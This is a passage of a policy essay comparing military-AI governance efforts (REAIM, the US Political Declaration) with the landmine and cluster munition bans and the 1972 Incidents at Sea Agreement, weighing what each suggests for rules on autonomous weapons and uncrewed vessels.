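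The Pathways have no nuclear provision, and China still did not sign. Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* summarises the views of an analyst named Jin, who says Beijing finds phrases such as "responsible use" vague. According to Jin, Beijing also sees nothing in the framework to offset the advantage of countries that developed the technology first, and fears that the rules would entrench Western dominance. If Jin is right, dropping the nuclear provision could not have been enough to win China back.

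Jin also argues that the United States stayed out to avoid transparency and keep its freedom of action. The Pathways would have constrained it little, so the administration's general dislike of such agreements is probably a better explanation. The United States has not broken completely with REAIM. It joined the regional consultation for Europe and North America in June 2025, well after the change of president, and sent a small delegation to A Coruña. Just Security notes that it has not rejected REAIM in the way it has rejected a UN role in governing AI.

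The organisers have never invited Russia, because of its invasion of Ukraine. Moscow says that a narrow group of countries is trying to impose ready-made solutions on everyone else. In 2024 it voted against the first Dutch and South Korean resolution at the UN, objecting similarly that the text reflected the views of a non-inclusive group. An invitation might not have changed much, since Russia has resisted new rules in forums where it has a seat. But excluding Russia gave it an objection that states outside the coalition could take seriously. Inviting it would also have had a drawback, because Ukraine, which signed in both Seoul and A Coruña, would have had to discuss the responsible use of weapons with its invader.

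### Did endorsement change what armies do?

There is little public evidence that it did. The best evidence comes from ten regional consultations that REAIM's hosts and their partners organised in 2024 and 2025, with UNIDIR's help, in cities including Singapore, Istanbul, Nairobi, Santiago, Seoul and Islamabad. Afina reports that by 2025 states in every region described progress since the year before. They had written, revised or begun to carry out national AI strategies and frameworks for their armed forces, and cited good practices in buying systems and reviewing their legality. Afina credits the "catalytic effect" of regular regional talks.

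That may be partly right, especially for smaller countries with few specialists of their own. But governments were reporting on themselves at meetings held by the sponsors of the process, and South Korea and Spain paid for the study. An army that buys AI also needs a policy on it in any case. A stronger test would be whether endorsers adopted legal reviews and testing rules sooner than states such as India and Israel, which attended the Seoul summit but did not sign.

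At each consultation in 2025, UNIDIR ran a table-top learning exercise built on a fictional scenario. The participants, who included officials and people from industry and universities, decided what assurances to demand when buying three kinds of AI: electronic warfare equipment, swarms of reconnaissance drones, and decision-support software. They then worked out how to respond to an incident. The exercise could show them which safeguards to put in a contract, but it did not test whether any army had included those safeguards in its contracts.

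Endorsers' other actions suggest that they saw no conflict between signing and adopting AI quickly. NATO, most of whose members have signed at least one of the texts, bought Maven in 2025. The Netherlands founded REAIM, yet Ermert (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, reports that the Dutch defence ministry's chief information officer, Jeroen van der Vlugt, said in A Coruña that the rule that a human must always trigger a weapon was outdated even for conventional systems.

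The United States is the clearest case. It had a policy on autonomous weapons and ethical principles years before it launched the Declaration, so the Declaration did not produce them. The Pentagon later neglected them despite the Declaration, mentioning responsible AI only in a subtitle in its 2026 strategy.

### The case for coalitions, and the test of 2025

Coalitions work quickly. The United States had 45 countries behind its revised text nine months after presenting the first version, whereas the CCW's members needed five years to agree on eleven principles. Coalitions can also go into detail. The Pathways cover audit trails and training for decision-support software, which the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons hardly touch. Other states can sign later, as thirteen did with the Declaration between November 2023 and the end of 2024, and a coalition's ideas can reach states that have not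 signed. Bruun and colleagues say that the sponsors' first UN resolution, which a large majority voted for, kept the spirit of the Blueprint but not its reference to weapons of mass destruction.

Critics can answer that these texts attract the states that need them least. Pakistan, Armenia, South Korea and Ukraine endorsed the Pathways, but their respective rivals India, Azerbaijan, North Korea and Russia did not. Greece and Turkey are among the few neighbours with a long-running military rivalry that both endorsed it. The confidence-building measures in the Pathways are therefore mostly available to countries that do not expect to fight each other.

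Adding detail also seems to reduce membership. The United States and China both signed the vague text of 2023, only the United States signed the fuller one of 2024, and neither signed the most practical one. A change of government in Washington explains part of this, but in Seoul China objected to a specific sentence.

The suspension of the Declaration in 2025 tested both arguments. In principle, the endorsers could have carried on, since the ten measures did not expire and no country needed American permission to follow them. Austria, Bahrain, Canada and Portugal were already leading working groups and could have called the second plenary themselves, but there is no public sign that they did. Madeline Mortelmans, a senior Pentagon official, had told Breaking Defense in 2024 that the Declaration was "not just a piece of paper", but little beyond the text remained once the Pentagon stopped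 supplying the agenda and expertise.

This result supports the critics in one respect. If the other endorsers had relied on the Declaration to restrain their forces or reassure their neighbours, they would have had strong reason to keep it going. It seems more likely that they valued it as a way to learn from the Pentagon and align themselves with the United States, and both benefits disappeared when the United States lost interest. States can make a political commitment quickly, but they can also drop it quickly. The United States ended work on the Declaration just by no longer organising meetings, whereas leaving the INF Treaty in 2019 required six months' notice and a statement of its reasons.

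REAIM also lost American support, but it survived. Its hosts rotate, and the Netherlands, South Korea, Spain and Kenya have all organised meetings, so no single government can end it by withdrawing. It now has fewer endorsers, and the only great powers among them are Britain and France, if those count. The comparison with the Political Declaration suggests a risk in building a coalition around a single powerful sponsor, more than a weakness in coalitions generally. REAIM is still limited in what it can do about relations between the United States, Russia and China, since none of the three has endorsed its latest text.

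### Nairobi in 2027

Kenya will host the fourth summit, the first in Africa, on 7 and 8 April 2027. Its envoy Philip Thigo wants to move from broad ethical principles to practice, according to The Standard, a Kenyan newspaper. The organisers of the A Coruña summit stated a similar aim beforehand, and the document they produced was more practical, but fewer states signed it.

Harjani suggests Kenya should stop making a new document the main goal. Working groups could write guidelines on particular problems, companies could have a permanent place to meet governments, and the regional consultations could do more to train officials from poorer countries. He thinks REAIM is better suited than the General Assembly to technical questions, such as how to test a targeting program or how AI affects a commander's decisions. Focusing on these questions would also give REAIM a different role from the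 UN's planned "structured dialogue", which matters because many governments in the consultations warned it against duplicating UN work.

Horowitz and Kahn want REAIM to take over some of the training and advice that the Declaration used to provide, and to stop worrying about how much the great powers take part. This makes sense for middle powers buying AI now, because a shared method for testing a drone is useful whether or not China adopts it. The working groups would have something to build on, since three of the four countries that led them with the United States (Austria, Canada and Portugal, but not Bahrain) have signed the Pathways.

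## The landmine and cluster munition treaties

Coalitions of like-minded states agreed treaties banning antipersonnel landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Both treaties came after talks in the CCW had stalled, and the United States, Russia and China joined neither. Some campaigners want to ban autonomous weapons in the same way. But between December 2025 and February 2026, five countries that border Russia left the landmine treaty.

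### Two exits from the CCW

An antipersonnel mine explodes when anyone, soldier or child, steps on it or trips a wire. In May 1996 the CCW's members tightened their protocol on mines, but armies could still lay long-lasting mines inside fenced and monitored fields. States that wanted a complete ban could not get one by consensus.

In October 1996 Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, held a conference in Ottawa with 50 states and 24 observers. He ended it by inviting governments to return in fourteen months to sign a finished treaty (Global Rift, *The Ottawa Treaty at 29*, 2026). This set a deadline before governments had agreed on a text. Those that disliked the idea could decline to take part, but they could not prevent the others from going ahead.

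Austria drafted the landmine treaty, and supporters revised it at meetings in 1997. The last round was in Oslo that September, under rules that allowed decisions by a two-thirds vote. The United States asked for an exception for Korea, a nine-year delay, an exemption for mines packed together with anti-tank mines, and a looser right to withdraw. The other delegations refused, and Washington announced that it would not sign. The conference adopted the treaty on 18 September, and 122 countries signed it in Ottawa that December.

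Members of the Mine Ban Treaty may never use, make, stockpile or transfer antipersonnel mines. They have four years to destroy their stocks and ten to clear their minefields, and they cannot opt out of any part of the treaty.

Norway used the same method for cluster munitions, which scatter bomblets over a wide area. Many bomblets fail to explode and lie on the ground like mines. In November 2006, a few months after Israel had used cluster munitions heavily in southern Lebanon, the CCW states failed to agree on negotiating a ban. Norway invited interested governments to Oslo, where 46 promised in February 2007 to finish a treaty by the end of 2008. In May 2008, 107 states adopted the treaty in Dublin.

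The Dublin text makes two concessions, partly to benefit US allies. It lets members fight alongside countries that still use cluster munitions. Its definition of cluster munitions also excludes weapons with fewer than ten bomblets if each bomblet can detect a single target and destroy or disable itself when it misses. The drafters treated a sensor that finds its own target as a safety feature, which is an awkward precedent for a ban on autonomous weapons.

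### Weapons destroyed and people hurt

Neither treaty has inspectors. Members report on their own compliance, and the campaigns behind the bans publish yearly surveys that partly make up for this. The figures below come from the International Campaign to Ban Landmines' *Landmine Monitor 2025* (2025), ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026), which reports on the next edition, and Mines Action Canada (2026).

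| | Antipersonnel mines | Cluster munitions |
|---|---|---|
| Members in late 2026 | 162 | 112 |
| Stocks that members destroyed | Over 55 million mines | 1.49 million munitions, holding 179 million bomblets |
| Recorded casualties in 2025 | 6,929, including other unexploded ordnance | 1,063 |
| Use by members | Signs of use by Ukraine; Thailand accuses Cambodia | None confirmed |
| Non-members that make them or have not ruled it out | 12 | 18 |

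The destroyed stocks are the best evidence that the treaties changed what armed forces did. Finland kept mines to defend its long border with Russia until it joined the landmine treaty in 2012, and then destroyed about a million of them. It very likely would not have done so without the treaty. In 2022 its armed forces wrote that they had adapted and did not see such mines as a "critical and necessary capability". Other countries probably destroyed some weapons that they would have scrapped anyway, because many of the stocks were decades old.

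The casualty figures are harder to interpret. The campaign counted about 25 casualties a day in 1999 and about nine in 2013, but 19 in 2025. The treaty contributed to the initial fall by taking mines out of arsenals and setting deadlines for clearance. But long wars in Angola and Sri Lanka also ended in those years, and foreign donors paid for much of the clearance. The United States, which never joined the treaty, was one of the three largest donors in 2024.

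The later rise does not mean that members stopped complying. Myanmar and Syria, which never joined, had half of the recorded casualties in 2025. Syria accounted for about nine-tenths of the increase over 2024, as people returned home after the fall of the Assad government. Improvised mines caused more casualties than any other type in 2024. They are used mainly by armed groups, which a treaty between states does not bind. Most cluster munition casualties in 2025, at least 927, were in Ukraine, and neither Ukraine nor Russia has joined the ban on those weapons.

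Production also fell. Of the more than 50 countries that once made antipersonnel mines, as many as 40 have stopped. Some of this change began before the treaty. The United States suspended its exports in October 1992, the month six organisations founded the campaign for a ban. The treaty turned the trend into an obligation and probably extended it much further.

### Did the bans restrain countries that never joined?

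Egypt, Israel, Nepal and the United States all stopped making mines without joining the treaty. Singapore stayed out too, but its only known producer, ST Engineering, said in 2015 that it had left the business. In June 2022 the Biden administration renounced the production and export of antipersonnel mines, with an exception for Korea.

Campaigners credit the stigma that the bans created. Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor (2025) cites protests by Israel and Cambodia, neither of which has joined the cluster munition treaty, over the alleged use of cluster munitions against them. This is weak evidence, since governments protest against most attacks on their territory. Votes in the UN General Assembly are a little better as evidence. In 2024, 173 states supported the yearly resolution in favour of the mine ban and only Russia voted against it. More than a dozen countries voted for such resolutions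 before joining the treaty.

The war in Ukraine undid much of the restraint. Congress has restricted exports of cluster munitions every year since 2009, but a president can bypass the rule by declaring a shipment vital to US security. According to Human Rights Watch (2026), President Biden approved at least seven transfers to Ukraine between July 2023 and October 2024. In November 2024 his administration announced it would send antipersonnel mines as well, contrary to its own policy. In August 2026 the Trump administration told Congress it was prepared to let Türkiye pass on cluster munitions containing more than 10 million bomblets. Most of the munitions are shells for a howitzer that the US retired in 1994.

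Israel also reversed course. It announced in 2020 that its last known manufacturer had stopped making cluster munitions, but in September 2025 it took on a three-year contract to produce them for the Pentagon.

The United States began sending Ukraine cluster munitions about 17 months into the full-scale war and antipersonnel mines about 33 months into it. The bans may have delayed these shipments, but the United States also hesitated to send tanks and long-range missiles, which no treaty forbids. Russia has used at least 13 types of antipersonnel mine in Ukraine, including some made as recently as 2021. On this record, the bans restrain countries that have not joined them mainly when those countries have little need of the weapons.

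### The withdrawals on Russia's border

On 18 March 2025 the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland recommended leaving the mine treaty, saying that security in the region had "fundamentally deteriorated" and that their forces needed "flexibility and freedom of choice". Finland's prime minister followed two weeks later, saying that Finland faced no immediate military threat but wanted more ways to prepare for one. The three Baltic states left on 27 December 2025, Finland on 10 January 2026 and Poland on 20 February. Lithuania had already become the first country to leave the cluster munition treaty, in March 2025, which the other four had never joined.

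*A New World Order Requires Bold Action* (Bjertén and Varella, 2025) reports that Poland told the UN that a NATO member must keep a "credible defense posture", and that Finland promised not to lay mines in peacetime. Finland, Lithuania and Poland have indicated that they will produce mines again.

UN Secretary-General António Guterres, the ICRC and at least 22 members of the treaty objected, mostly on humanitarian grounds. ICRC President Mirjana Spoljaric also rejected the idea that there are "safe" mines.

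The most damaging objections to leaving the mine ban treaty had come from the withdrawing countries' own generals. In January 2024 Latvia's armed forces advised against withdrawal. Their commander, Leonīds Kalniņš, said that other weapons worked better, that mines were ineffective against mechanised infantry, and that watching minefields around the clock would require many people. Estonia's commander, Andrus Merilo, told a parliamentary committee in December 2024 that there was "currently no need" to leave.

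Three months later Estonia's defence minister recommended leaving anyway. The generals may have changed their minds, a possibility Merilo had allowed for by saying "currently". But Donald Trump had also returned to office in January and cast doubt on American protection of Europe, which may have mattered more than any new study of mines. Governments that fear an invasion may want to show Moscow that they will use every available weapon, even one of modest value.

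Geography does not fully explain the decision either. Norway also borders Russia, but it stayed in and criticised the withdrawals. Its border is much shorter than Finland's, and it has backed the landmine ban since the 1990s and the cluster munition ban since the 2000s, so leaving would have done its government more political damage.

The treaty's exit clause probably encouraged the five to leave early. A member must give six months' notice, and if it is at war when the notice runs out, it remains bound until the war ends. A government that expects an attack therefore has to leave while it is still at peace.

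### Ukraine's "suspension"

Ukraine had not left the landmine treaty before its war with Russia, when a withdrawal could still have taken effect. On 18 July 2025 it notified the UN that it was suspending the treaty's operation until the war ended. It argued that it had joined while relying on the 1994 Budapest Memorandum, in which Russia, Britain and the United States promised not to use force against it. Russia's invasion, it said, was therefore a "fundamental change of circumstances", which can justify suspending some treaties under international law.

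The International Campaign to Ban Landmines answers that members promised never to use mines "under any circumstances", including wars that someone else starts. It adds that the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties does not let states invoke changed circumstances during an armed conflict. The first argument is stronger, because the Vienna Convention's article on hostilities leaves open how they affect treaties. The landmine treaty also forbids members to withdraw during a war, so it can hardly allow them to suspend it because of one.

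Ukraine had a poor compliance record before it announced the suspension. It missed its June 2010 deadline for destroying its stocks. It has told other members that it does not produce antipersonnel mines, but the campaign found social media posts in which Ukrainian volunteers raised money to 3D-print 10,000 of them for drones to drop. The campaign called other members' public reaction to the withdrawals and the suspension "relatively muted". That is understandable, because Ukraine is the victim of the war and Russia lays mines there on a far larger scale. But it also shows that the treaty's members have little leverage over a government that decides complying has become too dangerous.

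### How far the comparison with autonomous weapons holds

Like an autonomous weapon, a mine attacks without any further human decision once a soldier has armed it. The landmine treaty bans a way of triggering the explosive, not the explosive itself. Russia's MOB mine, for example, can be set off by a soldier's command or by a victim pulling a wire, and the treaty forbids only the second. The line between a piloted drone and an autonomous one also depends on who or what triggers the attack.

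The comparison with mines is weakest on military value. Kalniņš could call mines a small addition to Latvia's defences, but few commanders would now say that of drones. Autonomy makes drones more useful because one that needs no radio link can keep working when the enemy jams it. Five countries left the mine ban even though their armies had learned to do without mines, so a ban on a weapon they are learning to depend on would be harder to sustain.

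**Visibility.** Mines leave physical evidence. After a mine injured three Thai soldiers on 16 July 2025, Thailand accused Cambodia of laying new ones and used the treaty's procedure to demand an explanation through the UN. Cambodia said the mines were old. A British specialist who examined images of the mines concluded that they had been in the ground for no more than a few months. Photographs of a crashed drone, by contrast, would rarely settle whether a pilot or software had chosen the target. Campaigners could monitor which drones a country buys, but would find it much harder to document how its army uses them.

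The campaign against mines could stigmatize them by pointing to people who had lost legs years after a war. Common Dreams reports that the campaign has recorded more than 165,000 casualties from mines and other explosive remnants since 1999. Autonomous weapons have no comparable record. The ban on blinding lasers shows that revulsion can come before a weapon is widely used, but supporters of autonomous weapons can argue that better sensors will spare civilians, which nobody could say of an ordinary mine. The stigma would probably be strongest for autonomous weapons that target people, which the ICRC wants to ban.

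Dozens of countries could make landmines, and 36 former producers joined the ban, so its members could reduce the supply themselves. Members of a military AI treaty would have less control over advanced systems, which depend heavily on American and Chinese companies. They could refuse to buy from those companies but could not stop others from doing so. A ban on producing simple autonomous drones would be difficult to enforce even inside member states. If volunteers can print mines at home, small workshops can probably put targeting software on a hobby drone.

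### A treaty without waiting for the CCW

Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), published four days before the CCW Review Conference, warned that inaction would leave civilians "dangerously exposed". Supporters of the Ottawa model can now argue that the conference led to another two years of talks with no promise of a treaty. If the CCW fails again in 2028, one government could invite willing states to negotiate outside the CCW. At the pace of the Ottawa process, they would sign a treaty in early 2030.

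The mine and cluster munition bans give this plan some support. A treaty could give its members a clear rule to put into national law and military contracts. States that were not ready at first could join later, as Finland did with the mine ban fifteen years after the Oslo conference. Members would mostly comply in ordinary times. Human Rights Watch (2026) reports no confirmed use of cluster munitions by any member of that ban since it was adopted in 2008.

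A separate treaty might also draw concessions from the great powers. In 2011 the United States, with support from Russia and China, backed a CCW protocol that would have banned cluster munitions made before 1980. About fifty states blocked it because it was much weaker than the Dublin treaty and would have given the newer weapons a legal endorsement. The great powers had offered a limit they had not accepted five years earlier, but the stronger ban made it harder for the states that supported that ban to accept the offer.

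Opponents answer that the most important states, including the United States, Russia, China, Israel and Ukraine, would mostly stay out of the treaty. Countries near Russia that left the mine ban to keep more options might do the same. The treaty would then mainly restrain governments that had no plans to use autonomous weapons, and any member that faced a stronger rival would have a reason to leave.

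Egypt and Iran also still object that supporters negotiated the mine ban outside the UN. Supporters of a military AI treaty could meet that objection by asking the General Assembly to open the negotiations. But opponents could then attend, slow the talks and weaken the text. Canada and Norway avoided this by inviting states that shared their aim.

The opponents are right that such a treaty would do little in the near term to restrain the great powers. It could still affect what a hundred other countries buy, and it would be most likely to succeed if it focused on weapons that target people, which are the most similar to mines. Countries near Russia might reject even that narrow a ban, because drones in Ukraine attack individual soldiers every day.

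The drafters would also have to decide whether members could withdraw during a war. Allowing this might make nervous governments more willing to join and to stay in during peacetime, but the ban could then disappear in the wars it was written for. Under the mine treaty's rule, a member that feared an invasion would again have to leave before the invasion began.

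## The Incidents at Sea Agreement and rules for uncrewed systems

On 25 May 1968, a Soviet bomber made several close passes of the US aircraft carrier *Essex* in the Norwegian Sea, then crashed during another pass, killing its entire crew. Exactly four years later, the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which set rules for encounters between their warships and military aircraft on or over the high seas. Unlike the landmine ban, the agreement bound the two main rivals, though it didn't require either to give up any weapons. Several proposals for military AI use it as a model.

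### The rules of 1972

The crash followed nearly a decade of harassment at sea. Pilots buzzed ships, captains deliberately bumped rival vessels, and crews staged mock attacks. *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement* (Pedrozo, 2012) reports that Soviet warships also collided with the US destroyer *Walker* in the Sea of Japan. The United States proposed talks in spring 1968. The Soviet Union did not accept until November 1970, but the negotiators then needed only two rounds to reach an agreement.

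The Federation of American Scientists lists the main rules:

- Ships avoid collisions and do not disrupt the other side's formations. A ship may watch a rival's vessel, but from a safe distance.
- Crews do not simulate attacks, launch objects towards the other side's ships or light up their bridges.
- Pilots do not perform aerobatics over ships or drop hazardous objects near them.
- Each side usually gives three to five days' notice of anything it plans that could endanger ships or aircraft.

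The agreement sets no minimum distance between ships, so captains have to judge what is safe. It also does not limit the size or weapons of either fleet. In 1973 the two countries added a ban on mock attacks against merchant ships.

The navies also wrote a table of coded signals so that captains without a common language could announce what they were about to do. "UY1" followed by "120" means a ship is preparing to launch or recover aircraft on a course of 120 degrees. "RU2" followed by "5" means it will start turning to port in about five minutes. The other captain answers "ZL1" if he has understood and "ZL3" if he has not.

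The U.S. Navy's *United States/Russian Federation Incidents at Sea and Dangerous Military Activities Agreements* (2008), an instruction to American forces, explains what happens after a suspected violation:

1. The crew promptly reports the positions, speeds and signals of the ships or aircraft involved.
2. Navy headquarters can raise the matter with the Russian naval attaché in Washington. The instruction forbids officers to call this a diplomatic protest.
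3. Within 15 working days the crew sends a full report with charts and, if possible, video. The best footage shows part of the filming ship, so that viewers can judge the distance.
4. The two navies discuss the year's cases at a private meeting, which they hold in each capital in turn. The US Navy also prepares reports on its own alleged violations.

### What the incident counts show

Pedrozo writes that incidents fell from 100 a year to 40 within two years. He takes the numbers from an earlier article and does not define an incident. The Naval Historical Foundation's (2018) review of a book by the naval historian David Winkler mentions just over 300 reportable incidents since 1972 between US forces and the Soviet, Russian or Chinese navies, or about seven a year over the 44 years to 2016. The two counts evidently use different definitions, so neither gives a precise measure of the agreement's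 effect.

Some of the decline in incidents would probably have happened without the agreement. Relations between Washington and Moscow were improving, and US forces left Vietnam in 1973. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, Winkler partly blamed the earlier incidents on the Vietnam War, which brought the two navies close together.

Particular cases are better evidence. In September 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, and Soviet ships then harassed the American and Japanese crews searching for the wreckage. According to *Trust Began with a Lie* (Winkler, 2016), the United States complained through the agreement's procedure and the harassment stopped. Navy Secretary John Lehman said the same year that his pilots had also changed how they approached Soviet bombers after the Soviet side objected.

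### Why it survived the bad years

The Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979. The following April, the US Navy accused Soviet ships and aircraft of repeatedly violating the Incidents at Sea Agreement around the USS *Harlan County*, which was watching an exercise in the Barents Sea. The head of the US Navy considered postponing the yearly review, due in Moscow that May. A Pentagon lawyer argued that the review was the place to seek redress, and that a delay would let the Soviets claim that Washington had broken the agreement. The US delegation went (Winkler, 2022, *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations*). Its Soviet hosts kept pointing out that their navy had not invaded Afghanistan, and the Americans turned down the lavish entertainment outside the capital.

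The reviews continued through the early 1980s, when the two armed forces had broken off their other contacts. The longest interruption in that period came in 1985, when the United States postponed the meeting by six months after a Soviet soldier killed an American officer in East Germany.

The agreement was easy to keep because it did not reduce either fleet, and both navies gained from it because a collision could kill sailors on both sides. Each navy could also detect violations without the other having to expose its secrets. An American crew could film a Soviet violation from its own deck and did not need access to Soviet shipyards or manuals.

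The people in charge mattered too. Before the first review in 1973, Vice Admiral J.P. Weinel told the American delegation to take no interest in secrets and to accept that the Russians might be right. Officers could admit mistakes in private. An American diplomat who attended in the mid-1980s remembered a Soviet admiral conceding that one of his pilots had broken the rules and promising to punish him.

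Captain Edward Melanson, a veteran of the US delegation, thought the Soviet Navy also valued the agreement because direct dealings with the Americans set it apart from the other Soviet services. A navy with such a stake in an agreement will defend it at home when politicians want to cancel a meeting.

The agreement worked less well where the two countries disagreed about the law. In February 1988 Soviet ships bumped two American warships off Crimea. The warships were inside Soviet territorial waters, where the 1972 rules did not apply, and the two governments disputed the right of foreign warships to pass through. In 1989 they settled that question separately and signed a second agreement, on dangerous military activities, which extended similar procedures to land and territorial waters.

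Russian pilots have since broken the rules occasionally. In 2016, for example, one did a barrel roll around a US reconnaissance aircraft. The two navies still met in Moscow in May 2021, according to the U.S. Navy's *U.S. and Russian Navies Hold Annual INCSEA Consultations in Moscow* (2021). Neither navy appears to have announced a meeting since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, though the agreement was still in force at the end of 2023.

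### The same rules with China

China and the United States have agreed in writing to most of the same rules. In a 2023 article for the U.S. Naval Institute, Winkler traces them to the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998, which set up yearly talks. American negotiators avoided the phrase "incidents at sea" because it sounded like the Cold War. In April 2014 China, the United States and other Pacific countries confirmed that their navies would use a shared code of signals. That November the US and Chinese defence ministers signed rules of behaviour for encounters at sea, including a ban on aiming guns or fire-control radars at each other's ships. The two countries added rules for encounters between aircraft in 2015.

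Dangerous encounters have continued nonetheless. In October 2023 the Pentagon said it had counted more than 180 risky Chinese intercepts of US aircraft in two years, more than in the previous decade.

Hotlines have also helped when both governments wanted to talk. In June 1967, during the Six-Day War, Israeli forces attacked the US intelligence ship *Liberty*. President Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that American carrier aircraft were on their way to help the ship, so that Soviet commanders would not mistake them for an attack.

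Chinese officials have often not answered US calls. On 1 April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with a US EP-3 reconnaissance aircraft about 70 miles off the island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and the damaged EP-3 landed on Hainan, where China held its crew for eleven days. In the first hours, US officials telephoned Chinese counterparts who did not take their calls, even though the consultation agreement was already three years old.

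In February 2023, after a US fighter shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina, Defence Secretary Lloyd Austin asked to speak to China's defence minister, who declined. A month later, a Russian fighter hit an American drone over the Black Sea and brought it down. Russia's defence minister spoke to Austin the next day, even though the United States was arming Ukraine in its war with Russia.

### A licence to operate near China's coast

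Thomas Shugart, in CNAS's *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024), suggests that Beijing treats military contacts as a reward for better American behaviour. It broke them off in August 2022, after the speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan, and agreed to restore them in November 2023. The contacts were therefore missing when a crisis over Taiwan seemed most likely.

The two countries also disagree about where American forces may operate. A coastal state controls fishing and mining in its exclusive economic zone, which extends from the edge of its territorial sea to 200 nautical miles from shore. The United States holds that foreign forces may operate freely in this zone, while China claims a right to object to surveillance there. A rule that makes American surveillance flights safer also makes them easier to continue, so Beijing can see it as permission for flights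 it wants to stop. In June 2023 Li Shangfu, then China's defence minister, told a conference in Singapore that the best way to avoid incidents was for foreign warships and aircraft to stay away.

The US National Defense University concludes that China harasses American ships and aircraft to make surveillance more burdensome and risky. If so, China would lose a means of pressure by making these encounters safe. Admiral Samuel Paparo, now the US commander in the Pacific, has said he believes Chinese crews were following orders to be more aggressive. If the harassment is deliberate policy, rules meant to prevent accidents cannot do much to stop it.

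Pedrozo, who advised the Pentagon during the talks that led to the 1998 agreement, opposed a Chinese version of the 1972 agreement. He thought it would give China's navy an undeserved status as an equal. That argument is much weaker now, since China had no aircraft carrier in service when he wrote and now has three. His other objections are more convincing today. The two countries interpret the law of the sea differently, and much of the harassment came from fishing boats and civilian patrol ships, which a navy-to-navy agreement would not cover. In 2009 two Chinese cargo ships forced the US surveillance ship *Impeccable* to make an emergency stop by halting in front of it.

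Winkler is more hopeful, and argues that an agreement signed on behalf of the two countries' leaders would carry more weight than one between defence ministries. That might make it harder for an official to cancel a meeting, but China's top leaders have usually ordered the breaks in contact themselves. His point about publicity is stronger, because both sides now post videos of dangerous manoeuvres online, and a Chinese admiral is unlikely to admit a pilot's mistake after millions of people have watched it.

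China's interests may also change. The Soviet Union accepted the 1972 rules when its fleet was operating around the world and needed the same freedom of movement as the US Navy. Chinese warships have begun to sail through the US exclusive economic zone off Alaska, which gives Beijing some reason to want its ships protected far from home.

### An agreement for autonomous incidents

When a crewed warship cuts across another's bow, the other captain can assume that someone chose to do it. If the vessel is uncrewed, the cause could be an order, a remote operator's mistake or a software fault. CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021), by Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, proposes an "international autonomous incidents agreement" to reduce this uncertainty, with rules that would govern a machine's visible behaviour rather than its code.

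Horowitz and Scharre also draw on prize law, which for centuries governed how ships could attack and seize one another in war. Captains at sea could not ask their governments for instructions, so governments agreed on rules in advance. Autonomous vessels that have lost their radio link are similarly unable to ask for instructions.

A country might declare that its autonomous ships will never fire first but will always fire back. Other navies would then have a reason to hold their fire, and if every country adopted the rule, no autonomous ship should start a fight. Horowitz and Scharre prefer rules of this kind, which states have an interest in keeping even when nobody enforces them. But other countries would have to trust the promise, and a faulty sensor could still make a ship fire back when nobody had fired at it.

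States could use paint, lights or a radio broadcast to show that a vessel is autonomous. The label would have to be simple, because many vessels can switch between remote control and autonomy, and even trained operators have misunderstood what their own systems were doing. States would also need a reason to label vessels honestly. A navy that thinks rivals will treat an uncrewed boat more roughly than a crewed one might prefer to hide that nobody is aboard.

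Countries could keep autonomous systems out of demilitarised zones, airliner routes or disputed waters. But a government may not want to keep any of its forces out of waters it claims, in case this weakens the claim.

Militaries could tell each other before they send autonomous systems into a disputed area, and use a hotline if something goes wrong. The 1972 agreement's rule of three to five days' notice could also cover sea trials of these systems, since a test that goes wrong can endanger other ships.

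Horowitz and Scharre also suggest sharing methods for testing military AI, though a rival that tests its weapons better will have better weapons. Another proposal would ban uncrewed vehicles that carry nuclear weapons. No country was known to deploy such vehicles in 2021, but Russia has since announced a test of Poseidon, an uncrewed, nuclear-powered torpedo designed to carry a nuclear warhead.

In February 2020 Zhou Bo, a senior colonel in the Chinese army, called for US-Chinese confidence-building measures that would include military AI, and cited the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement as an example.

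### Proposals since 2024

Shugart proposes introducing these ideas in stages. The United States and its allies would first adopt rules for their own uncrewed vessels and aircraft. The United States would then ask China for small additions to the existing agreements, and later for broader ones, such as shared radio frequencies and a promise not to blind each other's navigation sensors. Either side could suspend most of the rules at any time, which makes them easier to accept but also means that one side might suspend them in a crisis.

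Horowitz, Kahn and Mahoney (2020), in *The Future of Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence*, warned that Cold War measures would probably fail unless states adapted them. States that have never fought with a new technology cannot be sure how it changes the unwritten rules of war. The US and Soviet navies had years of collisions and near misses to learn from when they reached their agreement in 1972, but navies would be writing many of the rules for autonomous vessels before incidents occur.

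CNAS's *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026) recommends measures that would prevent accidents without placing unrealistic limits on military innovation. Later that year, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. Lonergan's *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) classes the channel as a confidence-building measure rather than arms control. She would judge it by whether it makes each side more transparent to the other and accidental escalation less likely.

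Lonergan thinks both governments have a motive for such measures. They want the military advantages of AI, but they fear its effects on decisions about nuclear weapons. China also sees AI as a possible threat to the Communist Party's rule. That could complicate an incident channel, because the two governments may define an AI incident differently.

Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) call for a "habit of talking" in *Before the first AI crisis*. The naval reviews support this idea, since the officers who had to discuss the *Harlan County* in 1980 had already been meeting for seven years.

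Others disagree about whether trust has to come first. Brookings' *Steps toward AI governance* recommends that Washington and Beijing adopt some measures to make AI-powered military crises less likely and others to limit the damage. Xiao, in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, replies that confidence-building requires efforts to overcome the security dilemma, in which each side's defensive preparations look threatening to the other. The Soviet case suggests that this is too demanding, because the US and Soviet navies kept meeting even though they were still preparing to sink each other in 1980.

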